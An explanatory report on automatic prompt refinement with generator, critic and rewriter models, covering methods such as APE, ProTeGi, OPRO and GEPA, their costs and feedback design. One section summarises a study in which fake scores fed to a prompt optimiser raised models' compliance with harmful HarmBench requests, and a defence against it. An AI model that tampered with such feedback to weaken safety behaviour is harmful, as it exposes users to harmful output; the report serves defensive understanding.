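# Automatic prompt refinement with generator and critic language models, and whether optimised prompts transfer between models

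## How a prompt-refinement loop works

Automatic prompt refinement, also called automatic prompt optimisation, uses software to improve the instructions that people give to a language model. The software, which usually includes other language models, rewrites the instructions and tests each new version. A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text in reply to whatever it receives, which is called the prompt. Refinement is most useful when someone sends the same instructions thousands of times with a different input each time, for instance to screen comments for hate speech or to answer questions from a set of documents.

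*Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a prompt into an instruction and optional worked examples. Wolfe's *Automatic Prompt Optimization* also includes background context, the input, and the tags or headings that organise the parts. In a refinement loop, only the input changes from run to run, so "the prompt" from here on means everything except the input.

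### Why wording matters

Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's results. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested three similar phrases with Google's PaLM 2-L model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model answered 71.8% of the problems correctly with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." It answered 49.4% correctly with a phrase that combined the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." Layout can matter even more. Sclar and colleagues, cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning.

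Measurements on later models are less dramatic but point the same way. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the text of questions from six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. Typos, stray spaces and similar damage to words cost Claude Opus 4.5 up to 6.5 points and GPT-5 up to 9.3, averaged over the tests. Paraphrase cost GPT-5 5.7 points but Claude Opus 4.5 only 0.4. (GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so its losses may be larger than most users would see.)

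That 0.4 is weak evidence about where gains from refinement can come from. If paraphrasing a prompt hardly changes a strong model's results, a rewritten prompt has to help mainly by adding information about the task. Consistent with this, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reports that later models depend less on carefully crafted examples but still react to phrasing, the requested output format and unstated grading criteria.

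*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) tries to explain why rewording a prompt shifts the output even when the meaning stays the same. It treats the model as a mathematical function and uses a Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating a function near a point. In practice, though, people cannot tell whether a prompt is good by reading it. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) write in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* that we know little about how well any instruction suits a given model, and can measure its quality only by running it.

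### Why people refine prompts instead of retraining

The other way to improve a model on a task is to retrain it, which means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Many users cannot do this because they reach the best models through an API, an interface that accepts and returns text but doesn't expose the weights. Some companies sell retraining as a service, but the largest of these services is shrinking. OpenAI notified developers on 7 May 2026 of changes to its self-serve service. According to an email quoted in a customer's forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can run new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

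Refinement also works with little data. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used 50 development examples per task. Yang and colleagues used 3.5% of the GSM8K training problems, or about 260.

Researchers usually measure how much work a refinement loop takes by counting rollouts. A rollout is one run of the model on one example under one prompt, together with its score. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared their prompt optimiser with reinforcement learning, which retrains a model by rewarding good outputs. They used the small open model Qwen3 8B. Reinforcement learning took 24,000 rollouts per task and raised the average score over six tasks from 45.2 to 48.9. Prompt refinement took about 3,900 and reached 54.9. Reinforcement learning still scored higher on one task, a set of competition mathematics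 problems (38 against 32). The rollout count leaves out the calls that rewrite the prompt, so it somewhat understates the work refinement takes.

Running a refinement loop can be cheap. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 141 optimisation runs on eight models, plus 24 baseline evaluations, for around $800 in total, or less than six dollars a run. However, for seven of the eight models, evaluation cost more after optimisation than before.

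### Once round the loop

A refinement loop has three roles. The generator is a model that carries out the task using the current prompt; its weights stay fixed. The critic scores the generator's output and may also explain what is wrong with it. The critic can be a language model or a simple rule, such as a check against an answer key. The rewriter is a model that proposes a new prompt.

One model can fill several roles in separate calls, and the same model often serves as both critic and rewriter. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), for example, the generator is a Qwen3.5 model, while the larger GPT-5.5 both diagnoses failures and proposes changes. Papers use different names for these roles, and Yang and colleagues use "scorer" for what this report calls the generator.

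*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) describes a simple loop. Someone writes a first version of the prompt, called the seed prompt. The generator uses it on a batch of examples, and the critic, here a comparison with the known answers, marks each output right or wrong. The rewriter receives the failures and the current prompt, with a request to analyse what went wrong and produce revised versions that keep the task and the output format. The generator then runs each of these candidate prompts on a different batch of examples, and the candidates that score best go into the next round. Krazius and colleagues allowed three rounds. Other loops stop when the budget runs out or when scores level off.

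Many loops add a step between scoring and rewriting. Pryzant and colleagues first ask a model to describe the flaws in the prompt that could have led to a group of errors, then ask for an edit that fixes those flaws. The description is textual feedback, which some papers call a "textual gradient" by analogy with the numerical gradients that show in which direction to adjust a network's weights.

In *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), refining a prompt raised a model's score on a reasoning task from 77.8% to 91.9%. The seed prompt contained instructions to think step by step and finish with a number in a fixed format. The refined prompt kept the format and added a procedure: list each item with its quantity, add up the list, check that the items are relevant to the question, and double-check the count. Most of the change was the addition of a method for this kind of question,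 rather than rewording.

### The objective and the three sets of examples

The goal has a compact mathematical form. Let p be the prompt, x an input, and f(x; p) the generator's output on x under p. Let s be the critic's score for that output, between 0 and 1, given reference material y, such as a correct answer or a set of software tests. The loop looks for

best p = arg max over p of E[ s( f(x; p), y ) ], using at most B rollouts

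where E stands for the average over all the examples the task could produce and "arg max" means the p that makes this average largest. The weights inside f never change. Zhou and colleagues set the problem up as a search for the highest expected score, and Agrawal and colleagues write the budget B into it. Nobody can run a model on every possible example, so in practice the loop works with the average over the n examples at hand:

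(1/n) × [ s( f(x₁; p), y₁ ) + … + s( f(xₙ; p), yₙ ) ]

The budget bites quickly. Ten candidates on 100 examples already take 1,000 rollouts, and that is a single round.

The loop also cannot use gradient descent, because a prompt consists of words, which do not change by small amounts, and an API returns no gradients. Some methods avoid the first problem by tuning soft prompts, which are strings of numbers, instead of words. Wolfe points out that this requires access to the model's weights, and that the result is unreadable and cannot be used with another model. The loops discussed here search over ordinary text.

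Because the loop tests prompts on a limited sample, it can produce a prompt that works well on that sample but not on other examples. To guard against this, researchers divide their examples into training, validation and test sets. They give the rewriter errors from the training set, use the validation set to choose between candidates, and use the test set only once, after the search, to measure the final prompt. The winner's validation score can't replace the test score, because a prompt that comes first among many candidates probably owes part of its lead to luck.

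Krazius and colleagues split 100, 200 or 300 examples equally between training and validation and kept 200 others for the test. Choosing between prompts can take far more rollouts than learning from the training examples. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, most rollouts were used for validation, and the loop had used only 79 to 737 rollouts on the training set when it reached its best performance.

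Early work was less strict about keeping test data out of prompt selection. Yang and colleagues chose prompts by training accuracy, with no separate validation set by default, and their main GSM8K table lists the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models. Pryzant and colleagues appear to report the best test score among the prompts that survived the last round. Selecting results by test score probably makes the published gains in both papers a little too high.

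### Refining a prompt and refining an answer

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar loop to improve an answer rather than a prompt. A model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, up to four times. In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The model criticises this as slow and suggests a formula, and the revised program uses n(n+1)/2.

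Self-Refine improves a single answer, so each new question needs its own rounds of criticism. Refining a prompt takes a lot of computation once, but the refined prompt then applies to every new input with no more computation than an ordinary run. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the two "instance optimization" and "prompt optimization", and note that only a prompt has to generalise. Self-Refine therefore needs no training set, while a prompt loop does, and results for one are poor evidence about the other. With Self-Refine, GPT-4's preference score on dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but this doesn't show whether any reusable instruction would have done as well.

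Some systems fall between prompt refinement and answer refinement. In *GRADRAG* (Pedinotti and Santus, 2026), an evaluator criticises an answer about a long document, and an optimiser then rewrites the prompts of the components that searched the document and wrote the answer. The prompts return to their original wording after each question, so the system is closer to answer refinement.

### From instruction search to reflective evolution

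The main ideas appeared within about three years. In November 2022 Zhou and colleagues presented APE, which has a model propose instructions from a few input-output pairs and keeps the highest-scoring one. In May 2023 ProTeGi, by Pryzant and colleagues, added written criticism of errors. In September 2023 OPRO, by Yang and colleagues, gave the rewriting model a history of earlier prompts with their scores. In October 2023 DSPy, by Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, introduced a toolkit in which the programmer declares each step's inputs and outputs and supplies some examples and a metric, and the software works out the prompts. TextGrad, in June 2024, extended written criticism to systems that connect many model calls and other tools. GEPA, in July 2025, combined reflection on the full record of each run with an evolutionary search that keeps a varied pool of prompts.

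All of these methods can improve on a seed prompt's score, but the seed is often a single careless line, so a prompt written by a competent person is a more useful comparison. Zhou and colleagues called their method "human-level" because its instructions matched or beat human ones on all 24 tasks in one collection. The loop that Krazius and colleagues tested averaged between 74.0% and 74.3% over six datasets, slightly below the 74.5% of the plain prompt it started from.

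It remains unclear whether the loop writes better prompts than a person who knows the task, and whether its prompts still work on a different model. A refined prompt is ordinary text, so anyone can paste it into another model, but the loop shaped it in response to one generator's errors. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts refined on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts refined on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This result covers only one pair of models and one direction of transfer.

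## Building the critic

A refinement loop can improve only what its critic measures, and the critic's feedback is the rewriter's only information about the generator's errors. The designer therefore has to decide how the critic will score outputs and how much it will report besides the score. The simplest critics compare outputs with an answer key. Others use a language model to produce a score or written criticism, and the most elaborate designs also refine the critic's own prompt.

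### Answer keys and numerical scores

Exact-match scoring needs no language model. A program compares the generator's answer with the known one and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, so it suits classification, multiple-choice questions, arithmetic and other tasks with one right answer. It requires a known answer for every example and a fixed output format so that the program can find the generator's answer. A correct answer in the wrong format counts as an error, so a loop can raise its score just by getting the generator to follow the format.

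A summary or translation has no single right version, so researchers often score it with ROUGE, which measures how many words the output shares with a reference text. *CriSPO* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a low ROUGE score may come from the wrong length, a more formal vocabulary or a different layout. The score alone does not show the rewriter which of these to fix.

A language model can also grade the output. This suits tasks where people recognise a good result but can't write down a rule for it. In *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) refined prompts for removing personal information from documents, using models as critics in two ways. For messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, a model compared the quality of the replies before and after anonymisation. For biographies, a model acted as an attacker and proposed three names for the person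 described, and the anonymisation failed if the right name was among them. The attacker is probably the more trustworthy critic, since its guesses are either right or wrong, whereas a judgement of quality depends on the judge's preferences. Loiseau and colleagues warn that automated evaluators may give too little weight to rare but serious leaks.

Comparing two outputs may also be easier for a model than grading one on a fixed scale. In *Feedback Descent* (2025), the evaluator picks the better of two versions and adds written comments.

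### Criticism on several aspects

CriSPO is a method for tasks with free-text output, mainly summarisation. In its usual set-up, the critic receives the current prompt and ten examples, each with the generator's output and a reference text. It lists aspects for comparing outputs with references, such as length, style and missing facts, and describes how they differ on each. It then picks out phrases in the prompt that could have caused the differences and suggests changes that would help on all ten examples. The rewriter receives this criticism along with the best earlier prompts and their scores.

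One of the worked examples in *CriSPO* is a chat in which Tegan mentions a friend request from her ex-boyfriend's brother and Valentia advises her to ignore it. The seed prompt merely asked for a summary. The reference has two short sentences, but the generator wrote four longer ones. Here are two kinds of feedback that a rewriter could receive about this result:

- Useless: "Score: 33.3."
- Useful (condensed from the critic's output): The summaries are longer than the references and include unimportant details, while some key details are missing. State the expected length, for instance one or two sentences, and ask for only the most important points.

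The next prompt asked for one or two sentences and scored 42.1 on this chat, and a later one scored 75.6. Both scores come from a single training example, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure the prompts' quality. The later prompt also told the generator to look for plot points such as who will borrow a dress. Nobody in Tegan's chat borrows a dress, so the detail presumably came from another training conversation. A rewriter can therefore copy accidental features of the examples into a prompt.

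He and colleagues compared CriSPO with OPRO, which gives its rewriter no criticism. CriSPO's ROUGE scores, averaged over four summarisation datasets, were 3.0 to 4.6 points higher on each of four models. Three annotators noticed less of a difference when they checked 20 summaries for the facts in the reference. Their ratings were 0.63 for CriSPO, 0.59 for OPRO and 0.58 for a hand-written prompt.

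The separate aspects seem to account for a good part of the gain. On one dataset, general criticism with no list of aspects scored 41.1, compared with 44.4 when the critic chose its own aspects. A fixed list of four aspects that the researchers wrote did just as well, at 44.5. Each figure is an average of only three runs, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.9, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

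This kind of critic suits long outputs that can go wrong in several ways at once. It helps less when the output is a single letter. On a multiple-choice medical test with Claude 3 Sonnet, CriSPO scored 57.9% and OPRO 57.7%. The method is also slow on long inputs, and a run with retrieved documents in the prompt took up to two days.

### What to include in the feedback

*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the GEPA optimiser from prompts to other kinds of text, including program code. Its critic returns a score plus any available diagnostic information, such as error messages or separate scores for separate goals. In tests on three tasks, one of them prompt refinement, the search converged four to six times faster with this information than with the score alone. On code for graphics processors, 40% of the programs ran more than 10% faster than the standard version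 when the rewriter received the diagnostics, and none did when it received only scores. However, experts had to design these diagnostics, which the paper lists as a limitation.

*MoMHa* (2026) reports a case in which written feedback lowered accuracy. On a synthetic text-classification task, a search that used only scores reached 41.0%. Adding a written summary of the results reduced this to 34.9%, while passing on the complete record of each run raised it to 57.0%. The likely explanation, according to *MoMHa*, is that the task involved several model calls in sequence and the summaries hid which call had failed. This is one experiment on one artificial task, but it is a reason to give the rewriter the record itself, or at least the relevant part, along with any summary, which is easy to do.

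A partly correct diagnosis may be no better than none. *BenchTrace* (2026) tested whether agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) avoid a failure after reflecting on it. Agents were more likely to avoid the failure later if they noticed it, located the step and diagnosed the cause correctly, but less likely if they located the step without diagnosing the cause correctly.

Including the correction in the feedback reduces the rewriter's guesswork. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026), the feedback states whether the generator missed an error or raised a false alarm, and includes the faulty sentence next to its corrected version. The rewriter can then infer the missing medical knowledge, for instance that a drug does not fit the symptoms. Loiseau and colleagues automated the writing of such a critic by giving a model the code of their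 scoring function and having it write a version that also explains the score. The model does this once per task, which keeps the explanations consistent between rounds.

### Two prompts in competition

A language-model critic has its own prompt, which a loop can also refine. *Prompt Optimization via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Do, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presented an early version of this idea. It adapts generative adversarial networks, a technique from image generation in which two neural networks train against each other, but changes only the models' prompts.

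The generator answers questions under a prompt made up of an instruction and a few worked examples. The critic, which Do and colleagues call the discriminator, receives an input with an answer and estimates the probability that the answer comes from the real data and not from the generator. If D(x, y) is this probability and G(x) is the generator's answer to x, the two prompts compete over the quantity

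J = E[ log D(x, y) ] + E[ log(1 − D(x, G(x))) ]

where E again stands for an average over examples. J is high when the discriminator recognises both real and generated answers for what they are. The discriminator's prompt changes so as to raise J, and the generator's prompt changes so as to lower it. In each round a rewriter produces five variants of every instruction and worked example, and the loop keeps a variant if it moves J in the desired direction. The rewriter only paraphrases and sees no criticism, so the discriminator acts purely as a source of scores.

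Do and colleagues prove that the generator's answers eventually become indistinguishable from real ones. The proof assumes models of unlimited capacity and a rewriter that can find the best possible prompt, so it is a poor guide to practice. In their experiments, three rounds worked best, and five often gave worse results.

Do and colleagues tested the method on 13 tasks with three models of the time. With ChatGPT, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 82.3% on the GSM8K arithmetic problems and from 71.0% to 74.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Pryzant and colleagues' ProTeGi was the next best method on both, with 79.9% and 72.1%. When Do and colleagues removed the discriminator, leaving the rewriter's paraphrases unchecked, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 71.6%, well below the original 79.4%. This is good evidence that paraphrases need checking, but it doesn't show that the check has to be adversarial.

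The discriminator also has to be about as capable as the generator. The model text-davinci-002 solved 50.8% of the GSM8K problems when it was its own discriminator, but 44.1% when the much smaller Vicuna 7B was the discriminator. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. A more lasting weakness of the design is that the discriminator rewards answers for resembling the real data, which wrong answers can also do.

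### Wrong answers in the feedback

The term "textual gradient" implies that written criticism shows which way to change a prompt. *Feedback Descent* gives a mathematical argument that good written feedback can do this, making the search far more efficient than one based on scores. If real loops work this way, feedback based on wrong answers should steer them toward worse prompts.

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every role. The three datasets were GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions), Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (problems with invented mathematical operators). Each run began with a one-line prompt and had ten rounds of rewriting, with three training examples per round. In the unvalidated runs, every new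 prompt replaced the old one without a check. In the validated runs, the loop wrote three candidates per round and accepted the best one only if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation questions. The researchers ran each unvalidated configuration 30 times and each validated one five times.

To produce wrong feedback, they shifted the correct option by one on GPQA, used a random answer on Web of Lies, and added a random whole number to the answer on Multistep Arithmetic. In other runs, they left the correct answer out of the feedback. They also compared a single request for a better prompt with the usual chain of three requests, which ask how the answer should change, then how the prompt should change, and finally for a rewritten prompt.

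Finally, they tried a learned critic, a model that judged the generator's answers without seeing the answer key. A separate loop refined the critic's prompt by comparing its judgements with the key. One version of the critic gave a verdict of right or wrong, and the other gave a score from 0 to 100.

| Change to the loop | Unvalidated runs (30 each) | Validated runs (5 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the feedback | No significant loss | No significant loss |
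| No answers in the feedback | Significant loss on Web of Lies only | No significant loss |
| One request instead of three | Significantly worse on Web of Lies only | No significant difference |
| Learned critic, right or wrong | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Learned critic, 0 to 100 | Significantly worse on Web of Lies only | No significant difference |

Wrong answers thus did less damage than missing ones. A random answer to a Web of Lies puzzle probably still shows the rewriter what an answer looks like and that "unknown" for all three people is seldom right. Melcer and colleagues conclude that loops mostly find the task's format and general instructions, such as to reason step by step or stay within the length limit. The loops rarely learn anything from a particular question.

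Other results in the same study support this reading. A model asked to improve the prompt without seeing any examples produced significantly better prompts than the default on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. In longer runs of 100 rounds, accuracy on the training questions was about the same at the end as after the first ten. Loops trained on wrong answers never learned to give them, whereas a network trained by real gradient descent would be expected to. Feedback from examples still beat the request without examples on Multistep Arithmetic, and also on Web of Lies in the unvalidated runs.

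*Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) found a similar tolerance for error in dialogue systems. Reversing 20% or 40% of the outside evaluations fed into the loop did not harm refinement, but reversing 60% did.

These findings are compatible with the benefits of error messages and full records. In the experiments by Melcer and colleagues, direct feedback contained little beyond the correct answer, and knowing the answer to one science question barely helps in solving the next. An error message, however, can point to a cause that will recur. This explanation is an inference from separate studies, but it suggests putting more effort into feedback that explains failures than into making every label perfect.

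### A false instruction that helped

To find out why one prompt did especially well on Web of Lies, Melcer and colleagues tested it with each of its eight sections removed in turn, and with each section alone. The section that mattered was an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles always have definite answers. That claim is false, but puzzles that can't be resolved are uncommon, and the generator was usually wrong when it answered "unknown", so the instruction raised its score.

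The instruction came from a mistake by a learned critic. In one batch the generator had answered "unknown" to every puzzle. The critic replied that in one of them all three people were telling the truth, when one person's status was impossible to determine. Later steps turned this into a general rule that such puzzles always have a solution. Direct scoring tended to produce milder and more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before giving up. The generator often followed this advice only in part, gave up early and scored lower.

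As this case shows, a good score is poor evidence that a prompt's instructions are true. A prompt like this one would fail on a set of puzzles where "unknown" was often the correct answer, and nobody could predict that from its score.

### How much the null results prove

The five-run results are much weaker evidence than the 30-run results. A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), Melcer and colleagues put the power of their comparison between right and wrong answers at 0.79 for the unvalidated runs and 0.12 for the validated ones. So if wrong answers did that much harm in validated loops, each test would have missed it about seven times in eight. The finding that a learned critic did no better than direct scoring has the same weakness. In the validated Web of Lies runs, the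 0-to-100 critic looked better than direct scoring, but the difference fell just short of the study's threshold for significance.

More runs would have been expensive. The experiments used tokens worth about $42,500 at list prices, and validated runs need many more tokens than unvalidated ones. The evidence is therefore weakest for validated runs, although many practical loops validate their candidates. All the results also come from a single model.

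Correct answers may matter more for choosing prompts than for writing feedback. When the training answers were already wrong, making the validation answers wrong too lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic, though this was an exploratory test that barely passed its threshold (p = 0.024 against 0.025). A team with few reliable labels would still be sensible to reserve them for validation. A learned critic is most worth trying when a small sample has reliable answers and the loop must also judge outputs without them.

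### Misdiagnosed errors

Earlier work had raised doubts about what critics contribute. In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to criticise and rewrite prompts for two weaker generators, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat. In one experiment, they flipped Llama's answers on the training examples and showed GPT-4 a sample of the flipped answers as errors. Refinement worked about as well with these invented errors as with real ones on three of four tasks, and slightly worse on the fourth, which involved counting objects.

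When Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the comments on the counting task by topic, the topics were also largely the same for real and invented errors, and for both generators. A frequent complaint was that the generator might not count "a" or "an" as one object. This complaint made up 12% of the comments on invented errors and 20% or more of those on real errors. GPT-4 sometimes raised it even when the prompt already gave clear guidance on this. From the second round onwards, more than half of all comments repeated a point GPT-4 had already made about the same prompt. Ma and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was guessing from general knowledge of the task instead of working out what had gone wrong.

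But some of the guesses were useful. Ma and colleagues took prompts from the first two rounds of criticism and searched for better wordings that kept the same meaning. On most tasks this beat the same search applied to the original prompts. The rewriter's first wording had therefore often failed to bring out what was useful in the criticism.

They also tried giving the critic a narrower job. The generator's prompt set out a procedure in steps, with an example of how to follow it. The critic had to find the step where the generator failed and break it into smaller ones. On the counting task, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 88.5% in two rounds. Without the example in the prompt, accuracy was only 38.5%, so the method depended on showing the generator how to comply. Current models follow instructions far better than Llama 2 did, so a gain that large probably wouldn't carry over to them.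 Asking the critic to find the failed step still seems better than asking it for general reasons, because someone can check its answer against the record of the run.

### Protecting the feedback

Loops tolerate a good deal of accidental error, which pushes a prompt in no particular direction, but they are more vulnerable to deliberate tampering because an attacker can choose the direction. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone manipulates a prompt optimiser's inputs. They used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing whether models comply, and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

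Manipulated feedback was substantially more dangerous than manipulated queries alone, raising the attack success rate by up to 48 percentage points. One simple attack, which used fake scores and needed no access to the scoring model, raised it by 23 points. Zhao and colleagues report that a lightweight defence that highlights parts of the optimiser's input cut that rise to 7 points without making the resulting prompts less useful. Because this result is for the fake-score attack, it does not show how well the defence would work against the strongest attacks.

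An attack can also do lasting damage, because a harmful instruction that gets into the accepted prompt affects every later input, whereas a harmful answer affects one user. Feedback therefore needs at least as much protection as the examples, and a person should read the final prompt before anyone uses it. A loop that takes its feedback from public ratings or outside services is more exposed to attack than one whose critic checks outputs against a private answer key.

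## Rewriting the prompt and choosing between versions

Refinement methods differ mainly in how they produce candidate prompts and choose between them. Some generate many prompts at once and keep the best, while others repeatedly revise an earlier prompt based on its failures. In both cases, testing the candidates takes most of the compute.

### One round by hand

Suppose a company wants a model to sort support tickets into four categories: billing, technical, account and other. The seed prompt lists the categories and instructs the model to choose one. The company has 40 labelled tickets for validation and a separate pool for training. With the seed prompt, the model classifies 28 of the 40 validation tickets correctly, or 70%.

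The loop now runs the generator on 12 training tickets. It gets four wrong, and the critic reads these four:

| Ticket | Right category | Generator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The app crashed while I was paying and you charged me twice. Please return one payment. | billing | technical |
| Since the update I can't log in. Please reset my password. | account | technical |
| My invoice won't open. The page stays blank. | technical | billing |
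| The export button has never worked, so I want a refund. | billing | technical |

The critic writes that the prompt has no rule for tickets that touch two categories, and that the right category seems to depend on what the customer wants done. The rewriter uses this feedback to produce two candidate prompts. Candidate A adds the sentence "If a ticket mentions several problems, choose the category of the action the customer wants from us." Candidate B adds "Any ticket that mentions a payment, an invoice or a refund is billing."

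A scores 31 on the 40 validation tickets and B scores 27, so the loop keeps A and drops B. Both candidates came from the same feedback, but B's rule is too crude. It would fix the first and last errors in the table, leave the invoice ticket wrong, and misfile other tickets that mention a payment in passing.

The round took 135 model calls:

- 40 to score the seed prompt on the validation tickets
- 12 to find errors in the training tickets
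- 1 for the critic
- 2 for the rewriter, one per candidate
- 80 to score the two candidates on the validation tickets

Of these, 120 calls did nothing but measure prompts. The next round costs 95 calls, because the loop already knows A's score. In general, a loop with R rounds, b training examples per round, m candidates per round and n validation examples needs

calls = n + R × (b + 1 + m + m × n)

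which comes to 990 for ten rounds of this example. The product m × n dominates, so a designer who wants a cheaper search has to test fewer candidates or test each one on fewer examples. Testing on fewer examples has a price of its own, since even a lead of three tickets in 40 could easily be luck.

### Generate and select

The simplest method is APE, by Zhou and colleagues. It doesn't need a seed prompt or any written criticism.

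1. Show a language model a few input-output pairs (five in the main experiments) and ask for the instruction that links them. Repeat this until there are about 50 candidates.
2. Run the generator under each candidate on a small random sample of training examples.
3. Drop the candidates with low scores, test the others on fresh examples, and update their averages.
4. Repeat step 3 until only a few candidates remain. Score these on all the training examples and return the best.

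Steps 2 to 4 save rollouts by using few of them on obviously bad prompts, which are usually plentiful. On one of the harder tasks, half of the instructions written by the best model of the time were off-topic. Selection makes up for this, and even small models wrote some good instructions given enough attempts.

The main choice is therefore the number of candidates. When Zhou and colleagues raised this number from 4 to 128, test accuracy kept rising, but by less and less. Accuracy matched that of human-written instructions at 64 candidates, and they chose 50 as the default.

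APE also has an optional step in which a model writes variations on the surviving instructions and APE repeats the selection. This raised the average quality of the pool for about three rounds, but the best instruction usually stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the step adds little and left it off by default.

### Criticise, edit and keep the best few

ProTeGi, by Pryzant and colleagues, combines written criticism with a beam search, which develops several prompts (the beam) in parallel instead of only the current best. With the published settings, the procedure runs as follows.

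1. Put the seed prompt in the beam.
2. Run each prompt in the beam on 64 training examples and collect the errors.
3. Show a model the prompt with four of its errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them. Do the same for other groups of errors.
4. For each reason, ask for an edited prompt that fixes the problem, and then for two paraphrases of the edited prompt.
5. Choose eight of the new prompts at random for each parent. Estimate their scores and put the best four in the beam.
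6. Go back to step 2. After six rounds, return the prompt with the highest score.

By the second round, step 5 has 32 candidates to compare, and an equal number of tests for each would waste many of them on poor prompts. Pryzant and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, after the gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines with a limited number of coins. One of their rules, called UCB, always tests the prompt p with the highest value of

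Q(p) + c × √( log t / N(p) )

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of examples it has already faced, t counts the steps, and c sets how adventurous the search is. The first term favours prompts that have done well. The second is large for prompts with few tests, so a promising prompt doesn't drop out because of one unlucky start.

On a task of detecting jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules), the search reached an F1 score of 0.83 with UCB and 25 tests per candidate, but only 0.77 when it spread its tests evenly, even with 50 tests per candidate. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1.

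Beam search helped less consistently. It scored 0.85 on jailbreaks and 0.67 on detecting false political statements, compared with 0.80 and 0.63 for a single round of generating and selecting with the same total budget. On sarcasm, beam search scored 0.88 and the single round 0.87. These are averages of three trials with 150 test examples each, so the difference on sarcasm is too small to be meaningful. Scores on all the tasks peaked after about three of the six rounds, so the later rounds were mostly unhelpful.

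### Propose from a history of scores

OPRO, by Yang and colleagues, drops the criticism and relies on the rewriter to notice which kinds of prompt score well.

1. Score one or more starting prompts on a fixed sample of training examples.
2. Write a request that contains the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, three random training examples, and an instruction to write a new prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.
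3. Send this request eight times to get eight new prompts.
4. Score the new prompts and add them to the history.
5. Go back to step 2, for up to 200 steps.

The search worked better when the request listed the earlier prompts from lowest score to highest, perhaps because models give more weight to what comes last. Including the scores also helped. The rewriter's temperature, a setting that controls how much its output varies, had to be moderate. At low temperatures the rewriter often repeated the same instruction for tens of steps, and at high ones it tended to ignore the earlier prompts.

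OPRO is simple but needs many rollouts. A full run writes 1,600 prompts and tests each on about 260 GSM8K arithmetic problems, which takes roughly 416,000 generator calls. Most of those calls improve the results very little. In one run, the prompt "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% on the training questions at step 6. The best prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", scored two points higher, at 80.2%, but appeared at step 107, after about 210,000 more calls.

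Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the random training examples in the request with questions that earlier prompts had got wrong, but the results were about the same. They concluded that the errors alone didn't show the rewriter what had caused them. Written criticism is supposed to supply that explanation.

### Reflect on traces and keep the specialists

GEPA, by Agrawal and colleagues, gives the rewriter much more to read: the full record, or trace, of each run, the score, and any comments from the evaluation. It works on systems that may contain several prompts, such as one for writing a search query and one for summarising the documents found.

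1. Score the seed system on every validation example and put it in a pool.
2. Pick a candidate from the pool by the rule below, and pick one of its prompts to work on, taking the prompts in turn.
3. Run the candidate on three training examples and collect the traces, scores and comments.
4. Ask a model to work out from these what went wrong or right, and to rewrite the chosen prompt.
5. Run the new version on the same three examples. If its average score is no higher, discard it.
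6. Otherwise, score it on every validation example and add it to the pool.
7. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out. Return the candidate with the highest average validation score.

The selection rule in step 2 is unusual. For each validation example, GEPA records which candidates scored highest. It removes any candidate that another dominates, meaning the other scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks one of the remaining candidates at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which that candidate is among the best. Economists call a set of undominated options a Pareto frontier, hence the "Pareto" in GEPA's full name, Genetic-Pareto.

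Suppose there are four validation examples. Candidate A gets the first three right, B gets the first two, and C gets only the fourth. GEPA drops B because A dominates it, then picks A three-quarters of the time and C the rest. A search that always developed the prompt with the highest average would never develop C, even though only C solves the fourth example.

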